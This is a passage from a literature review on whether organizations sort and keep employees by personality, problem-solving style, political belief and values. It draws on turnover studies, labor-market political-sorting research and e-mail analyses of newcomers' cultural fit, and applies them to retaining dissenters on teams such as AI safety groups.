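*Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations* (Bradley-Geist and Landis, 2012), an earlier study that used the second index, found more support for homogeneity. It examined 1,103 managers from 25 organizations and 17 occupations, and judged most of the groups homogeneous on most scales. The exception was sensing–intuition, one of the two scales on which the European managers in the other study most often agreed. If organizations reliably sorted people on particular traits, one would expect both studies to find homogeneity on the same traits.

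The European researchers suggested that the variety they found might reflect complementary fit, in which organizations hire people who supply what their colleagues lack. But hiring without regard to personality would also produce just as much variety.

When 4 percent of the variance lies between organizations, the spread of scores among colleagues is 98 percent as wide as in the whole sample. An employer would hardly notice the difference among typical staff, but it can matter for people with rare scores. For example, an organization's average might be 0.2 standard deviations above the general average, which is a typical distance in this case. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.3 percent of all managers score at least two standard deviations below the general average, but only 1.2 percent of this organization's managers do. Among 200 managers, that is two or three people instead of four or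 five.

### Employer or occupation

Colleagues may also be alike because they do the same work. Suppose accountants average 60 on some scale and designers 40, wherever they work. A firm with 80 percent accountants and 20 percent designers will average 56, and a firm with the opposite mix will average 44. A survey would show a difference between the firms, even though neither firm prefers a particular kind of accountant or designer.

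*A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* (Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, 2009) compared 6,582 people from eight organizations and eight occupations. People in the same organization had relatively similar personalities, and people in the same occupation were even more alike. The European replication cites similar results from Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones, who found in 1998 that occupation had a larger effect than organization, and from King and colleagues, who later found the same for two of five traits, neuroticism and extraversion.

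Occupation seems to matter even before anyone is hired. Billsberry compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of people seeking similar work elsewhere, the companies' employees and their senior managers. Applicants' values suited the type of work they wanted, and after Billsberry controlled for this, they did not significantly match the values of the particular company. This suggests that some apparent attraction to an organization is attraction to a type of work. However, utility companies may be too similar to give applicants much reason to choose between them on values, and a campaigning charity could well attract a more distinctive group.

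This is a reason for an employer that wants a varied staff to recruit from several occupations. A safety team of only machine-learning researchers, even ones chosen for their unusual personalities, will probably be less varied than one that includes an accident investigator and a lawyer.

### Long-serving staff and changes over time

The homogeneity hypothesis holds that an organization's staff become more alike over time, and a single survey can't measure that change. Some researchers have instead compared newer staff with longer-serving staff. If misfits leave, the longest-serving staff should differ least from one another.

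Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, tried this with 87 women who managed stores for a book retailer. He compared managers with less than eighteen months' service, eighteen months to five years, and more than five years. On judging–perceiving, the variance fell from 884 in the newest group to 432 in the longest-serving. It also fell on sensing–intuition and thinking–feeling, but rose from 499 to 808 on extraversion–introversion. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising in groups of 19, 42 and 26 people.

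Denton then compared 15 sales districts. In districts where managers had served longer on average, they varied less on judging–perceiving (a correlation of −0.61) but more on extraversion–introversion (+0.63). He counted the study as further support for the hypothesis and suggested that extraversion might not affect success as a bookstore manager. That explanation may be right, but he offered it after seeing the result, and the correlation against the hypothesis was as strong as the one in its favour.

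Denton and Billsberry also disagreed about what it meant that the managers worked in separate stores and seldom met. Denton thought it made his study a demanding test, since any similarity had to arise without much contact, while Billsberry thought it might explain why the individual results were not significant.

Other comparisons also gave mixed results. According to Billsberry, a 1991 study by Jordan, Herriot and Chalmers of 344 managers in four British organizations found that senior managers were no closer to their organization's typical personality than junior ones. Denton describes a 1995 study by Day and Bedeian in which nurses who differed from their co-workers in conscientiousness had stayed longer. Denton also cites work by Ostroff and Rothausen that supports the theory, in which people with longer service fitted their organization better on six of nine measures.

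Even a clear difference between newcomers and veterans would be hard to interpret. The veterans joined earlier, when the employer may have hired a narrower range of people, and they have had more time to change. Either could make them alike even if no misfits had resigned.

Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, avoided these problems by following people over time. They used a German household panel that recorded personality and occupation between 2005 and 2017, and separately analysed people who joined, stayed in and left occupations. They also measured how similar occupations were, so that a move from surgery to pharmacology counted as smaller than one from surgery to gardening.

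People with similar personalities joined similar occupations. People who differed more from others in their occupation were more likely to leave it, and those who stayed in similar occupations became more alike. All three patterns held in every period studied.

The last result suggests that socialization can affect even personality, which researchers have often treated as fixed. However, the German study does not show how much hiring, resignation and socialization each contribute within organizations, because a nurse who leaves one hospital for another stays in the same occupation.

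### How little of the theory has been tested

Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues reviewed forty years of this research in *Do the People Make the Place?* (*Journal of Management*, online April 2025, in print January 2026). Of more than 6,000 articles that cited attraction-selection-attrition theory, they found 321 that based hypotheses on it. Only 77 of those tested any part of the theory. Many of the others applied it to individuals, teams or occupations, although it is a theory about organizations.

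Only one published study had directly tested whether attraction, selection and attrition make an organization homogeneous. It is most likely *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018), in which Oh, Han and colleagues measured personality repeatedly and estimated the effect of each process separately. The 1998 survey of 13,000 managers tested whether organizations differ, but they could differ because of the occupations they employ, their locations or the effect of work on the people in them, so the survey does not count as a direct test.

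The central hypothesis has therefore been poorly tested, but not refuted. Many of the 321 studies assumed it, so the number of studies is a poor measure of how well supported it is.

### Whether similar staff perform better

Schneider predicted that homogeneity would harm organizations, but Van Iddekinge and colleagues report that several studies linked it to better performance. Ployhart, Weekley and Baughman studied service employees in *The structure and function of human capital emergence* (2006) and found that wider variation in personality within jobs and organizations often went with lower satisfaction and performance. The European replication describes a 2017 study of 152 organizations by Schneider and Dave Bartram, in which greater similarity on every major trait except extraversion was associated with better financial results. It also cites research on 47 military teams, in which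 those that varied more in agreeableness performed worse.

Similarity may well help in some kinds of work. Denton suggested that shop staff who are alike in agreeableness and conscientiousness could give customers a consistent standard of service. He added that this is an advantage only if the standard is high, since staff can also be alike in being disagreeable.

The average level of a trait can also produce a misleading link between similarity and performance. On a scale from 1 to 5, a company whose employees average 4.8 for conscientiousness has little room for variation. If conscientious staff do better work, the company will perform well and its employees will be similar, even if similarity contributes nothing. Researchers therefore need to compare organizations with the same average. Ployhart and colleagues measured both averages and variances, and found that they sometimes interacted.

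Success may also cause similarity, as Van den Steen argued about shared beliefs. He argued that people learn the same lessons from shared experience, which applies less easily to personality. But a profitable company attracts more applicants than a struggling one, so its managers can insist on the kind of person they like, and it can afford to keep those people. To distinguish cause from effect, researchers could measure similarity in one year and see whether it predicts later performance among companies that had been doing equally well.

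The order of events is clearer in *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, a study of 1,125 American startups. Startups whose founders had differing political affiliations were more likely to shut down. The founders came together before any closure, so simple reverse causation is unlikely. Some other difference between the teams could still explain the closures. For example, founders who share a political outlook may have known each other longer, and old friends may be slower to give up on a company. Mixed teams also seemed to do worse on funding and number of employees, but those results were less robust.

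None of these findings rules out the harm Schneider had in mind, because a study conducted in stable years would miss it. A survey of existing employers would also miss companies that had already failed because of their uniformity.

### From personality to beliefs

Most of these surveys measured personality, not cognitive diversity. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (Giberson, Resick and Dickson, 2005) examined personal values as well as personality in the 32 organizations whose leaders Giberson compared with their staff, and reported evidence of homogeneity within them. However, values are still different from beliefs about facts.

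Sorting by belief could easily be stronger than sorting by personality. An interviewer can simply ask a candidate for her opinion on a policy, while her neuroticism is harder to judge. The study of startups found that people with similar politics were more likely to found companies together, even after the researchers controlled for gender, age, location and industry. Founders choose their partners more freely than most employees choose colleagues, so the pattern may be weaker in a large organization. It may also depend on the kind of organization, since a candidate's politics might never come up at an accounting firm, but her views about a cause almost certainly will at an organization founded to promote it.

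Beliefs can also change more readily than temperament. A new employee could abandon a forecast after one good conversation. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or socialization*, used 21 years of data on the top management teams of 823 American firms to examine whom the firms appointed and how individual executives' political activity changed.

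## Studies that follow people into and out of organizations

A one-off survey covers only an organization's current members. To find out what made those people alike, researchers need records of who applied, who was hired and who resigned. The older studies with such records mostly measured personality, and a couple measured how people solve problems. More recent ones use voter rolls, party membership or political donations to infer what people believe.

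### Hiring at three Korean companies

According to the Fox School of Business at Temple University, where three of the researchers worked, Oh and colleagues tracked the careers and personality scores of employees at three South Korean companies: a manufacturer, a bank and a pharmaceutical firm. They measured extraversion, conscientiousness, openness to experience, agreeableness and neuroticism in several waves, and estimated how applying, hiring and leaving each affected the scores.

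Colleagues became more alike over time, as measured by the standard deviation of their scores. Hiring contributed most to this, and people's choice of where to apply contributed most to the differences between companies. Both can be true because a bank may attract calmer applicants on average than a manufacturer, even if each company's applicants are equally varied. Colleagues converged most on extraversion, and the companies diverged most on neuroticism.

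It makes sense that hiring would narrow the range more than resignations do. A company might reject nine in ten applicants but lose only one in ten employees in a year. Extraversion is also probably the easiest of the five traits to judge in an interview.

The result about applying is less secure. Oh and colleagues had only one company from each industry, so they could not easily tell whether people chose a particular bank or chose banking. In Billsberry's study, the graduates who applied to British utility companies had chosen a type of work. He also spoke to the heads of four university careers centres, who said graduates typically pick a kind of job and then apply for every such opening with an attractive salary and location.

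The Korean study is mildly encouraging for people hired because they differ from the staff, since they have already passed the stage that does most to make colleagues alike. But an unusual belief may go unnoticed in an interview and cause trouble only later, so departures could reduce differences in belief more than differences in extraversion.

### An oil company's recruits over fifteen years

Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, studied only attrition. They reanalysed data that Cowan and Dreher reported in 1983 on 529 managers, professionals and technical staff whom a multinational oil company hired between 1964 and 1966. All took a ten-scale temperament test during their first two years. Fifteen years later, 174 still worked there.

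If misfits had left, the 174 who stayed should have been more alike than the original 529, but they barely were. The standard deviation was on average 2 percent smaller among them, and on two of the ten scales it was larger. Average scores also hardly changed. Bretz and Dreher concluded that personality had little or nothing to do with who left, and argued that their sample was big enough to reveal virtually any effect.

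That last claim is too strong. The study compared the whole cohort with the people left after each round of departures, so someone who stayed for fifteen years appears in all four groups. The calculation therefore treats 529 people as 1,427 separate people, and comparing a group with a larger group that contains it makes differences look smaller.

The published averages allow a comparison that counts each person once. Counting this way changes little on most scales, but one scale, personal relations, runs from critical and fault-finding (low) to cooperative and tolerant (high).

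| When they left | People | Average score for personal relations |
|---|---|---|
| Within three years | 112 | 21.7 |
| After three or four years | 110 | 21.0 |
| After five years or more | 133 | 20.9 |
| Still employed after fifteen years | 174 | 22.6 |

Fault-finders were somewhat more likely to leave. Leavers as a whole scored a little over a quarter of a standard deviation higher on fault-finding than people who stayed. Chance alone would produce differences this large among the four groups about once in a hundred tries, but with ten scales, the chance of at least one such result is nearly one in ten. The hint is worth following up because an organization that wants people to spot its mistakes would particularly miss its fault-finders. The fault-finders who left also did so late, whereas Schneider expected misfits to discover the mismatch and leave early.

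Bretz and colleagues found equally weak evidence on where people apply when they had 211 students choose between two employers shown on videotape. The 116 who chose the individualistic company scored only a quarter of a standard deviation higher on need for achievement than the 95 who chose the other, and the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. A formula using all fourteen measured needs predicted 60 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the more popular company.

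In *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998) studied 681 people in five organizations and reached a more favourable conclusion. The personalities of people who intended to leave differed from those of people who intended to stay, in ways that depended on both the organization and the occupation. The researchers suggested that a suitable occupation can compensate for an unsuitable organization. For instance, an introvert might be unhappy in most jobs at a boisterous sales company but content in its accounts department. However, the researchers measured only intentions, and people who say they will leave often stay.

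### How people solve problems

Differences in temperament are only loosely related to cognitive diversity. Two studies came closer to it by using a questionnaire from the British psychologist Michael Kirton, who distinguished adaptors from innovators. Adaptors prefer to solve a problem within the accepted way of working, while innovators tend to question it. If asked to reduce errors in a safety test for AI models, an adaptor might tighten the scoring rules, while an innovator might ask whether the test measures the right thing. The questionnaire measures preference, not ability, so either could be the better engineer.

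David Chan (1996), in *Cognitive Misfit of Problem-Solving Style at Work*, compared the problem-solving styles of 253 engineers with the style their work mainly called for, then checked three years later who had left. Engineers whose style didn't match their work were more likely to have left. They had not performed worse than the others, and the mismatch helped predict departures even after Chan took performance into account.

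This is some of the best evidence that people leave because of how they think, since it concerns actual departures over several years. The engineers who left were as good as those who stayed, which also counts against the explanation that people who think differently leave because they are bad at the job.

Chan measured mismatch with the work, though, not with colleagues. An innovator whose job is to invent new tests would count as a good match even if all their colleagues were adaptors. Employers therefore have some control over this kind of misfit, and they create it when they hire someone for an unconventional approach and then assign them routine work.

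A person can also stay in an organization but have little influence. Hayward and Everett (1983), in *Adaptors and innovators*, compared the questionnaire scores of managers in a British local authority with previously published scores. They concluded that adaptors were more likely than innovators to progress in local authority work, unless the authority had selected the innovators for a specific purpose.

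The comparison is indirect, because managers' careers cannot be reconstructed from their present scores. But the exception is relevant to people hired to add cognitive diversity. Those with a defined task, such as redesigning a failing service, can point to it when colleagues complain about the disruption. They lack that defence if they were hired in the vague hope of fresh thinking, and a manager deciding on promotions may then notice only the disruption.

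### Executives who differ from their teams

The 1991 study of top management teams by Jackson and others covered 939 executives in 93 teams at large American banks and financial holding companies. It compared them on age, length of service, level and subject of education, experience outside the industry and military service. These traits may affect how people think, but they are not measures of it. Billsberry reports that people promoted from inside the company resembled the existing team more than outside hires did. More varied teams also lost more of their members.

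Accounts of the study differ on who left. Billsberry writes that executives were more likely to leave the more they differed from the rest of their team. Jackson later wrote that executives who differed more were no more likely to leave than their teammates. Her account is safer to rely on because she helped run the study.

The distinction affects how long diversity lasts. If everyone on a mixed team leaves at the same higher rate, the departures do not make the team more uniform, but promoting their replacements from within would.

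An executive can also become a misfit without changing. Busenbark and colleagues (2022), in *Director departure following political ideology (in)congruence with an incoming CEO*, linked directors' departures from company boards to the arrival of a chief executive with different politics. A dissenter who has been happy for years under one manager may therefore leave soon after a new one arrives.

### Political misfits in private equity

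Bermiss and McDonald (2018), in *Ideological Misfit?*, tracked more than 40,000 investment professionals in American private equity firms over ten years. They estimated each person's politics from campaign donations and compared it with the firm's prevailing politics. Political ideology is closer to cognitive diversity than personality is, because it includes beliefs about how the economy and society work.

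The researchers expected both conservatives in more liberal firms and liberals in more conservative firms to leave sooner. The conservatives did, but the liberals were less likely to leave than the average employee, as Bermiss explains in an article for the LSE Business Review. Conservatives were also more likely than liberals to leave regardless of their firm's politics, so part of the difference was unrelated to fit.

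In follow-up interviews, both kinds of misfit described inhospitable firms and a feeling of detachment, but conservatives seemed to mind more. Bermiss proposed that the misfits who stay may be "tempered radicals", who try to reconcile their convictions with their employer's by pressing for modest changes, or may see themselves as missionaries. One vice president told the researchers there was "no better place to proselytise than in a place full of nonbelievers".

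This suggests that people who expect to change minds have a reason to stay, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep dissenters. If so, a firm could lose its dissenters by convincing them that nobody will ever listen. But the explanation was proposed after the result was known, and a liberal who accepts a job at a conservative firm may already be unusually tolerant of disagreement.

Some misfits who stay also conform outwardly by keeping quiet, which a count of resignations doesn't measure. One principal said that he and a conservative colleague "hardly ever" voiced their opinions. An associate who had once voiced hers later regretted it.

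Campaign donations measure the politics of only the few workers who make them, and these donors tend to be older, whiter and wealthier than other workers, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. Donors presumably also care more about politics, so the private equity results may overstate how much political misfit matters to an ordinary employee.

A 2020 study by Bonica and others found that physicians whose politics did not suit their workplace were also more likely to leave (cited in Chinoy and Koenen, 2024, *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*).

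### Why colleagues vote alike

To study how people with similar politics come to work together, Chinoy and Koenen matched public LinkedIn profiles with voter records and followed 34.5 million Americans from 2012 to 2021. A Democrat's or Republican's coworker was 10 percent more likely to share their party than a random person from the local workforce. If 40 percent of local workers were Democrats, for example, a Democrat could expect about 44 percent of her coworkers to be Democrats. After the researchers controlled for coworkers' age, sex, race, education, occupation, industry and neighbourhood, a coworker was still 3.7 percent more likely to share their party.

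The researchers used the timing of job changes to separate people's choice of workplace from the workplace's influence on them. Suppose two people make the same move between two companies, one in 2015 and the other in 2017. If the second person already resembles her future colleagues politically in 2016, the new workplace cannot be the cause, because she has not started there yet. Any additional resemblance in the first person, who has worked there for a year by then, is probably due to the workplace.

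Among about a million people who changed jobs once, roughly 80 percent of the political resemblance between them and their new coworkers existed before they arrived. For people who had not been registered with either main party, moving from a company with no members of a party to one with only members of that party raised their chance of registering with it by about 5 percentage points. The estimated effect on people who were already Democrats or Republicans was practically zero.

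For political identity, then, who joins matters much more than whether people change after joining. This may not hold for other beliefs, because people rarely change their party registration and the study covers only the first one to three years in a new job. An employee could keep her party registration and still adopt her colleagues' forecasts within months.

Applicants do some of the sorting. Chinoy and Koenen showed people advertisements for similar jobs, varying the salary and whether the advertisement emphasized liberal values. On average, Democrats would give up 2.9 percent of their pay, or about $1,700 a year, for the liberal version, and Republicans would give up 2.4 percent to avoid it. A quarter of Democrats would give up more than 6 percent. The researchers calculated that preferences of this size could produce about as much sorting as they observed. In a second experiment, people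 would give up 8 to 10 percent of their pay to avoid a company that donated to the other party, more than they would give up to have more colleagues from their own party.

Employers can therefore put off applicants without intending to. Descriptions of companies with many Democrats more often use words such as "community", "empower" and "impact". *Do Diversity Claims Cause Labor Market Sorting by Political Partisanship?* describes a field experiment with an American software company in which statements about valuing diversity disproportionately put off Republican job seekers. Some disliked the message, while others took it as a sign of what the company would be like to work for. So an employer that advertises its commitment to diversity could attract applicants with a narrower range of opinions.

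Employers may also select workers by party. *Politics at Work* (Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso, 2025) used records of party membership among business owners and workers in Brazil's formal private sector. Owners were considerably more likely to employ members of their own party, partly because political and social circles overlap, so an owner who hires acquaintances will hire fellow party members without trying to. But surveys, a field experiment and comparisons of pay and promotion within firms all indicated that owners' political preferences also influenced their decisions directly. If owners favour their own side in promotions too, someone who is hired despite not sharing the owner's politics may still struggle to reach a senior post.

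Sorting by party matters partly because political views can affect how people do their jobs. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* found that financial analysts tended to join brokerages whose analysts shared their politics. They also interpreted chief executives' statements on earnings calls through their own political views, and gave different weight to news about the company and news about the wider economy. Forecasts from a brokerage with politically similar analysts may therefore agree partly because the analysts make the same mistakes.

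Overall, sorting is modest and isn't growing. Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan studied 31 million American workers. According to their abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026), the average Democrat's coworkers are 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's. The gap falls to 2.9 points after allowing for location, industry and occupation.

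Employers themselves seem to sort people by party about as weakly as by personality. If every worker were either a Democrat or a Republican, the gap would equal the share of the variance in party that lies between workplaces. That share would be about 12 percent, or about 3 percent after accounting for location and type of work. The European survey of managers put organizations' share of the variance at between 0.3 and about 4 percent for each personality scale.

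The gap is wider among senior executives, at 14.7 points, and among political donors, at 14.8. The executive gap fits Van den Steen's prediction that beliefs will be most alike among a company's more important employees. New hires show only a slight tendency to join firms where more people share their politics, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith's Reuben Hurst and Co-Authors Map Political Fault Lines* (2026). In 2024 the overall gap was 11.0 points, almost the same as in 2012. If every workplace kept growing more uniform, the gap should have widened over those twelve years. Individual firms might still become more uniform with age if new, more varied ones keep replacing them.

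### Teachers who disagree about their school's mission

The private equity firms had a prevailing political outlook, but they did not exist to promote it. Public schools are closer to mission-driven organizations, since many people become teachers for reasons other than pay. *Mission Congruence* (Hayes and Stazyk, 2019) used a national survey that asked American teachers whether most of their colleagues shared their beliefs and values about what the school's central mission should be. A second survey a year later recorded where they were working. About 2,600 teachers took part in both, and 87 percent of them had said most of their colleagues agreed with them.

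Teachers who had said so were 11 percentage points more likely to be at the same school a year later. This estimate compares teachers in the same district and adjusts for salary, experience, qualifications, the characteristics of the school's pupils and whether the principal had left. With the fewest adjustments, the difference was 8 percentage points.

The study does not report a ratio of leaving rates, but we can estimate one. If 15 percent of all teachers leave their school in a year, an 11-point difference means that about 14 percent of those who see agreement leave, compared with 25 percent of the rest, or about 1.8 times the rate. At these rates, between six and seven out of ten teachers in the first group would still be at the school after three years, compared with about four out of ten in the second.

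Almost all of the difference came from people who gave up teaching. A lack of agreement more than doubled the probability that teachers would leave the profession, but had no clear effect on whether they moved to another school. In private equity, by contrast, misfits who left tended to join firms closer to their own politics. A field loses some of its variety of opinion when misfits give up the work altogether, as these teachers did, but not when they only change employers.

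Hayes and Stazyk warn that their results are only descriptive. Exhaustion or dislike of the principal may lead a teacher to feel that nobody shares her values. The survey also measured perceptions. A teacher might be mistaken about what her colleagues believe, or might think they disagree with each other as much as with her.

The question was also about purpose, not facts or methods. Two teachers who want every child to read might well say they share a mission even if they disagree about how to teach reading. The study is therefore better evidence about people who don't share an organization's mission than about people who share it but dispute a forecast.

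Hayes and Stazyk suggest that employees who value a mission may leave if they think the organization is making too little progress towards it. They also observe that organizations often keep their mission statements vague on purpose, so applicants can easily overestimate how well they will fit. An applicant might read her own priorities into a phrase such as "benefit humanity" and learn only after joining that her colleagues meant something else.

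### Which exit rates to assume

The earlier model assumed that dissenters leave twice as often as everyone else, which is at the high end of what these studies support. The table keeps the model's other assumptions, that 10 percent of the majority leave each year and that dissenters make up 30 percent of new hires.

| Dissenters who leave each year | Closest evidence | Of ten dissenters hired, number still employed after three years | Dissenters as a share of staff if 10% convert each year | Share if nobody converts |
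|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Liberal misfits in private equity | 7.8 | 16.9% | 34.9% |
| 10% | Personality at the oil company | 7.3 | 15.8% | 30.0% |
| 18% | Teachers who saw no agreement on the mission | 5.5 | 12.6% | 19.2% |

The 8 percent in the first row is only an example of a below-average rate. Conservative misfits in private equity and Chan's mismatched engineers belong somewhere below the second row, since both groups left more often than their colleagues. The banking executives fit none of the rows. If Jackson's account is right, a varied team raises everyone's exit rate, so the model predicts no loss of dissent from departures alone.

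Whether people leave seems to depend more on how they differ than on how much. Personality had little effect on who left, while a mismatch in problem-solving style or a disagreement about purpose had a larger effect, and the effect of political disagreement depended on which side a person was on. A single exit rate would therefore not fit everyone an organization hires for being different. An employee who shares its purpose but doubts its methods could be closer to the first row of the table than to the last, particularly if she thinks she can change her colleagues' minds.

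Conversion is also a larger threat than exit in this table. With equal exit rates and no conversion, dissenters make up 30 percent of the staff. Raising their exit rate from 10 to 18 percent lowers that share to 19 percent, but having a tenth of them convert each year lowers it to 16 percent. The studies of leaving provide some support for the 18 percent exit rate. The conversion rate is still a guess, and it could be close to zero for some beliefs, as suggested by the finding that committed Democrats and Republicans hardly ever convert.

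## How newcomers change after they are hired

The 10 percent conversion rate in the model is a guess because few researchers have tracked what people think after they join an organization. Unlike a resignation, a change of mind leaves no record, and employees who answer a survey may say what they think their employer wants to hear. One group of researchers looked for signs of change in the internal e-mail of an American technology company and found that newcomers soon learn to write like their colleagues. It is much less clear whether they also come to think like them.

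### Measuring fit from e-mail

*Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 10.24 million e-mails that 601 full-time employees sent one another over five years. Software sorted the words into 64 categories, such as swearing, negation, family, certainty and first-person pronouns. For each employee and each month, the researchers calculated what share of the words she sent fell into each category, and did the same for the words she received. They measured her cultural fit that month by how similar the two sets of shares were.

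To compare the profiles, they used a statistic called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two profiles are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common:

JS = ½ Σ O log₂(O/M) + ½ Σ I log₂(I/M)

O is a category's share of her outgoing words, and I is its share of her incoming words. M is the average of O and I, and each sum runs over all the categories. Cultural fit is the negative natural logarithm of JS, so a smaller divergence means a better fit.

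Suppose there were only two categories, casual words and formal words. A newcomer's e-mails are 10 percent casual and her colleagues' are 30 percent casual. The divergence between them is 0.047 and her fit is 3.1. If she moves halfway towards her colleagues, to 20 percent, the divergence drops to 0.010 and her fit rises to 4.6.

At this company, swearing accounted for more of the variation in fit than any other category, followed by religion and family. The researchers chose categories that reflect style more than subject matter, so two engineers who argue for opposite decisions in the same tone may fit each other better than two who agree but differ in whether they swear. An employee's fit can also rise without any change in her writing, if her correspondents start to write like her or she starts writing to different people.

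### Stayers, resigners and dismissed staff

The company's Chief People Officer said it strongly emphasized culture fit in hiring, yet newcomers varied widely in how well their language matched their colleagues'. The average newcomer's match started about 0.3 standard deviations below the company's mean and reached it by the end of the first year.

People who stayed kept adapting gradually. Those who eventually resigned followed the same pattern at first, but their fit peaked about halfway through their time at the company and then declined. The fit of those the company eventually forced out was low for the first third of their time there and then fell further. By the end it was about half a standard deviation below the mean, lower than the average newcomer's.

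Employees with a low fit (at the 5th percentile) had a 46 percent chance of being dismissed within three years, four times the chance for employees with a median fit. That is about 19 percent a year, compared with 4 percent. Over the same three years, the chance of promotion to manager was 48 percent for employees with a high fit (at the 95th percentile), about 32 percent for those at the median and 18 percent for those with a low fit.

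Newcomers' risk of dismissal depended on both their initial fit and how fast they adapted in their first six months. Starting with a fit one standard deviation higher lowered the risk by more than 40 percent. Improving by a third of a standard deviation per month, which was faster than about nine in ten newcomers managed, lowered it by 30 percent. Newcomers who started with a low fit but adapted quickly were less likely to be dismissed than those who started with a high fit but adapted slowly.

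Neither starting fit nor early adaptation clearly predicted resignation. However, the analysis included only 56 resignations, and both estimates pointed towards fewer resignations among people who fitted in. Srivastava and his co-authors found that early fit mattered more for dismissal than for resignation, but a moderate effect on resignation is still possible.

Schneider's account of attrition is mostly about people who choose to leave. At this company, about 23 percent of the 601 employees left involuntarily during the study, some because of downsizing, and 15 percent left by choice. An employer that wants to keep people who stand out should therefore look at how managers decide whom to dismiss, as well as why people resign.

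The causes are harder to establish. The researchers paired each employee who left with someone who had joined in the same month and stayed, and examined changes within each person, so stable differences in personality or skill cannot explain the whole pattern. But a manager who has decided to dismiss someone may stop sending her friendly messages, and an employee with another job lined up may stop joining in the office jokes. A late decline in fit could therefore result from a decision to quit or to dismiss someone. This explanation is less plausible for the slow start, though an employee who is struggling with the work might both write differently and lose her job.

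### Whether they say "we" without a prompt

An employee may write like her colleagues because she has adopted their language as her own, or because she is echoing what they have just written. Doyle, Srivastava and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two in *Alignment at Work*, using e-mails from the same company. They distinguished internalization from self-regulation. In internalization, which resembles conversion, a person identifies with a group and accepts its norms. In self-regulation, which resembles outward conformity, she works out the norms and adjusts her behaviour to comply.

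The researchers examined 407,779 pairs of messages and replies, with the replies written by 485 employees. For each kind of word, they measured how often an employee used it when the message she was answering did not contain it, and took this baseline as a sign of internalization. They then measured how much more often she used it when the message did contain it. They called this increase alignment and took it as a sign of self-regulation.

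For example, suppose "we" makes up 2 percent of the words in an employee's replies when her correspondent has not used it, and 3 percent when he has. Alignment is the difference in log-odds, ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.02/0.98), or about 0.42. If six months later the figure is 3 percent in both cases, her baseline has risen from 2 to 3 percent and her alignment has dropped to zero.

During their first six months, employees generally used "we" more and "I" and "you" less. Those who stayed or later resigned increasingly introduced "we" themselves. Those who later left involuntarily introduced it less and less, but became more likely to use it after a colleague had. They apparently knew what their colleagues expected but did not feel part of the group. Their use of the word later became more like everyone else's.

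This comparison excluded employees who had been at the company for less than a year, so it probably missed some of the worst misfits. Patterns in the first six months also predicted departures better than chance, but a manager could not reliably use them to identify which individuals would leave.

Saying "we" suggests that employees feel they belong, but they may still disagree with their colleagues. A committed dissenter might write "we are making a serious mistake", and the method would count this towards internalization. The rise in "we" among people who stayed is therefore encouraging for an employer that wants loyal dissenters, but it is weak evidence of whether they still dissent.

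### Sharing values and reading the culture

In *Deciphering the Cultural Code*, Lu, Chatman and colleagues (2018) combined the company's e-mails with surveys that asked employees about values. They measured two kinds of fit. Value congruence is how closely an employee's own values match her colleagues'. Perceptual accuracy is how well she can report what her colleagues value, whether or not she agrees. A newcomer who dislikes her company's competitiveness but can describe it precisely has low value congruence and high perceptual accuracy.

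Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava (2020) report in *The New Analytics of Culture* that employees who shared their colleagues' values were less likely to resign but performed no better. Employees who read the culture accurately conformed more in their language and performed better, but were no more likely to stay.

| | Reads the culture accurately | Reads the culture poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares colleagues' values** | Sounds like colleagues, performs well, tends to stay | Sounds different, performs less well, tends not to resign |
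| **Does not share them** | Sounds like colleagues, performs well, more likely to resign | Sounds different, performs less well, more likely to resign |

Managers are most likely to misjudge the employee at the bottom left. She sounds like everyone else and does good work, so her resignation surprises them. The employee at the top right wants to stay but may lose her job because she has misread what people expect of her.

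*Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, a later article on this research, attributes the difference to the situation people are in. They consult their values when they step back from daily work to consider whether they belong, and rely on their reading of the culture in routine dealings with colleagues.

A reorganization at the company also gave some employees new correspondents for reasons largely outside their control. This let Lu and colleagues separate peer influence from people's tendency to seek out others like themselves. The behavior of the people around them affected employees' language and how they read the culture, but it affected their values less.

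On this evidence, newcomers come to sound like their colleagues mainly through outward conformity. The people whose language conformed most were those who understood the culture best. If conversion were the main cause, they should have been those who shared their colleagues' values. The finding that values respond less to colleagues also counts against widespread conversion and fits the earlier result that committed Democrats and Republicans hardly ever switch parties after changing jobs.

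However, the surveys measured values, such as what makes a workplace desirable, rather than beliefs about matters of fact, on which people may change their minds more readily. Conversion could therefore be rare for values but common for the technical and strategic questions that divide AI safety researchers. This means we can't infer much about an organization's conversion rate from how alike its staff sound.

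An organization could estimate how often newcomers adopt the majority's views, and how often they only voice them, by asking employees to write down a private forecast before meetings and comparing it with what they say there. If a newcomer's spoken forecasts move towards the majority's over a year but her private ones don't, she is conforming outwardly. If both move, she has probably changed her mind, provided she trusts that her private answers stay private.

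### When dissenters stay but fall silent

In the worked example, 12 of the 100 employees were dissenters, and about a quarter of random ten-person teams had no dissenter. If half of the 12 keep quiet, about half of such teams have nobody who will voice dissent.

The silence can also spread. Lu and colleagues found that newcomers learn what their colleagues value partly by watching how they behave. A newcomer who never hears an objection may conclude that everyone agrees and keep her own doubts to herself, even if several colleagues share them. The organizational code in March's simulation would learn nothing from a slow learner who never revealed her beliefs.

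Silent disagreement may not last. Srivastava and colleagues cite research showing that hiding one's real views is emotionally taxing, and that people often resolve the strain by changing what they think and feel or by leaving. If so, some employees who now disagree silently will later change their minds or resign, and their employer has a limited time to hear from them.

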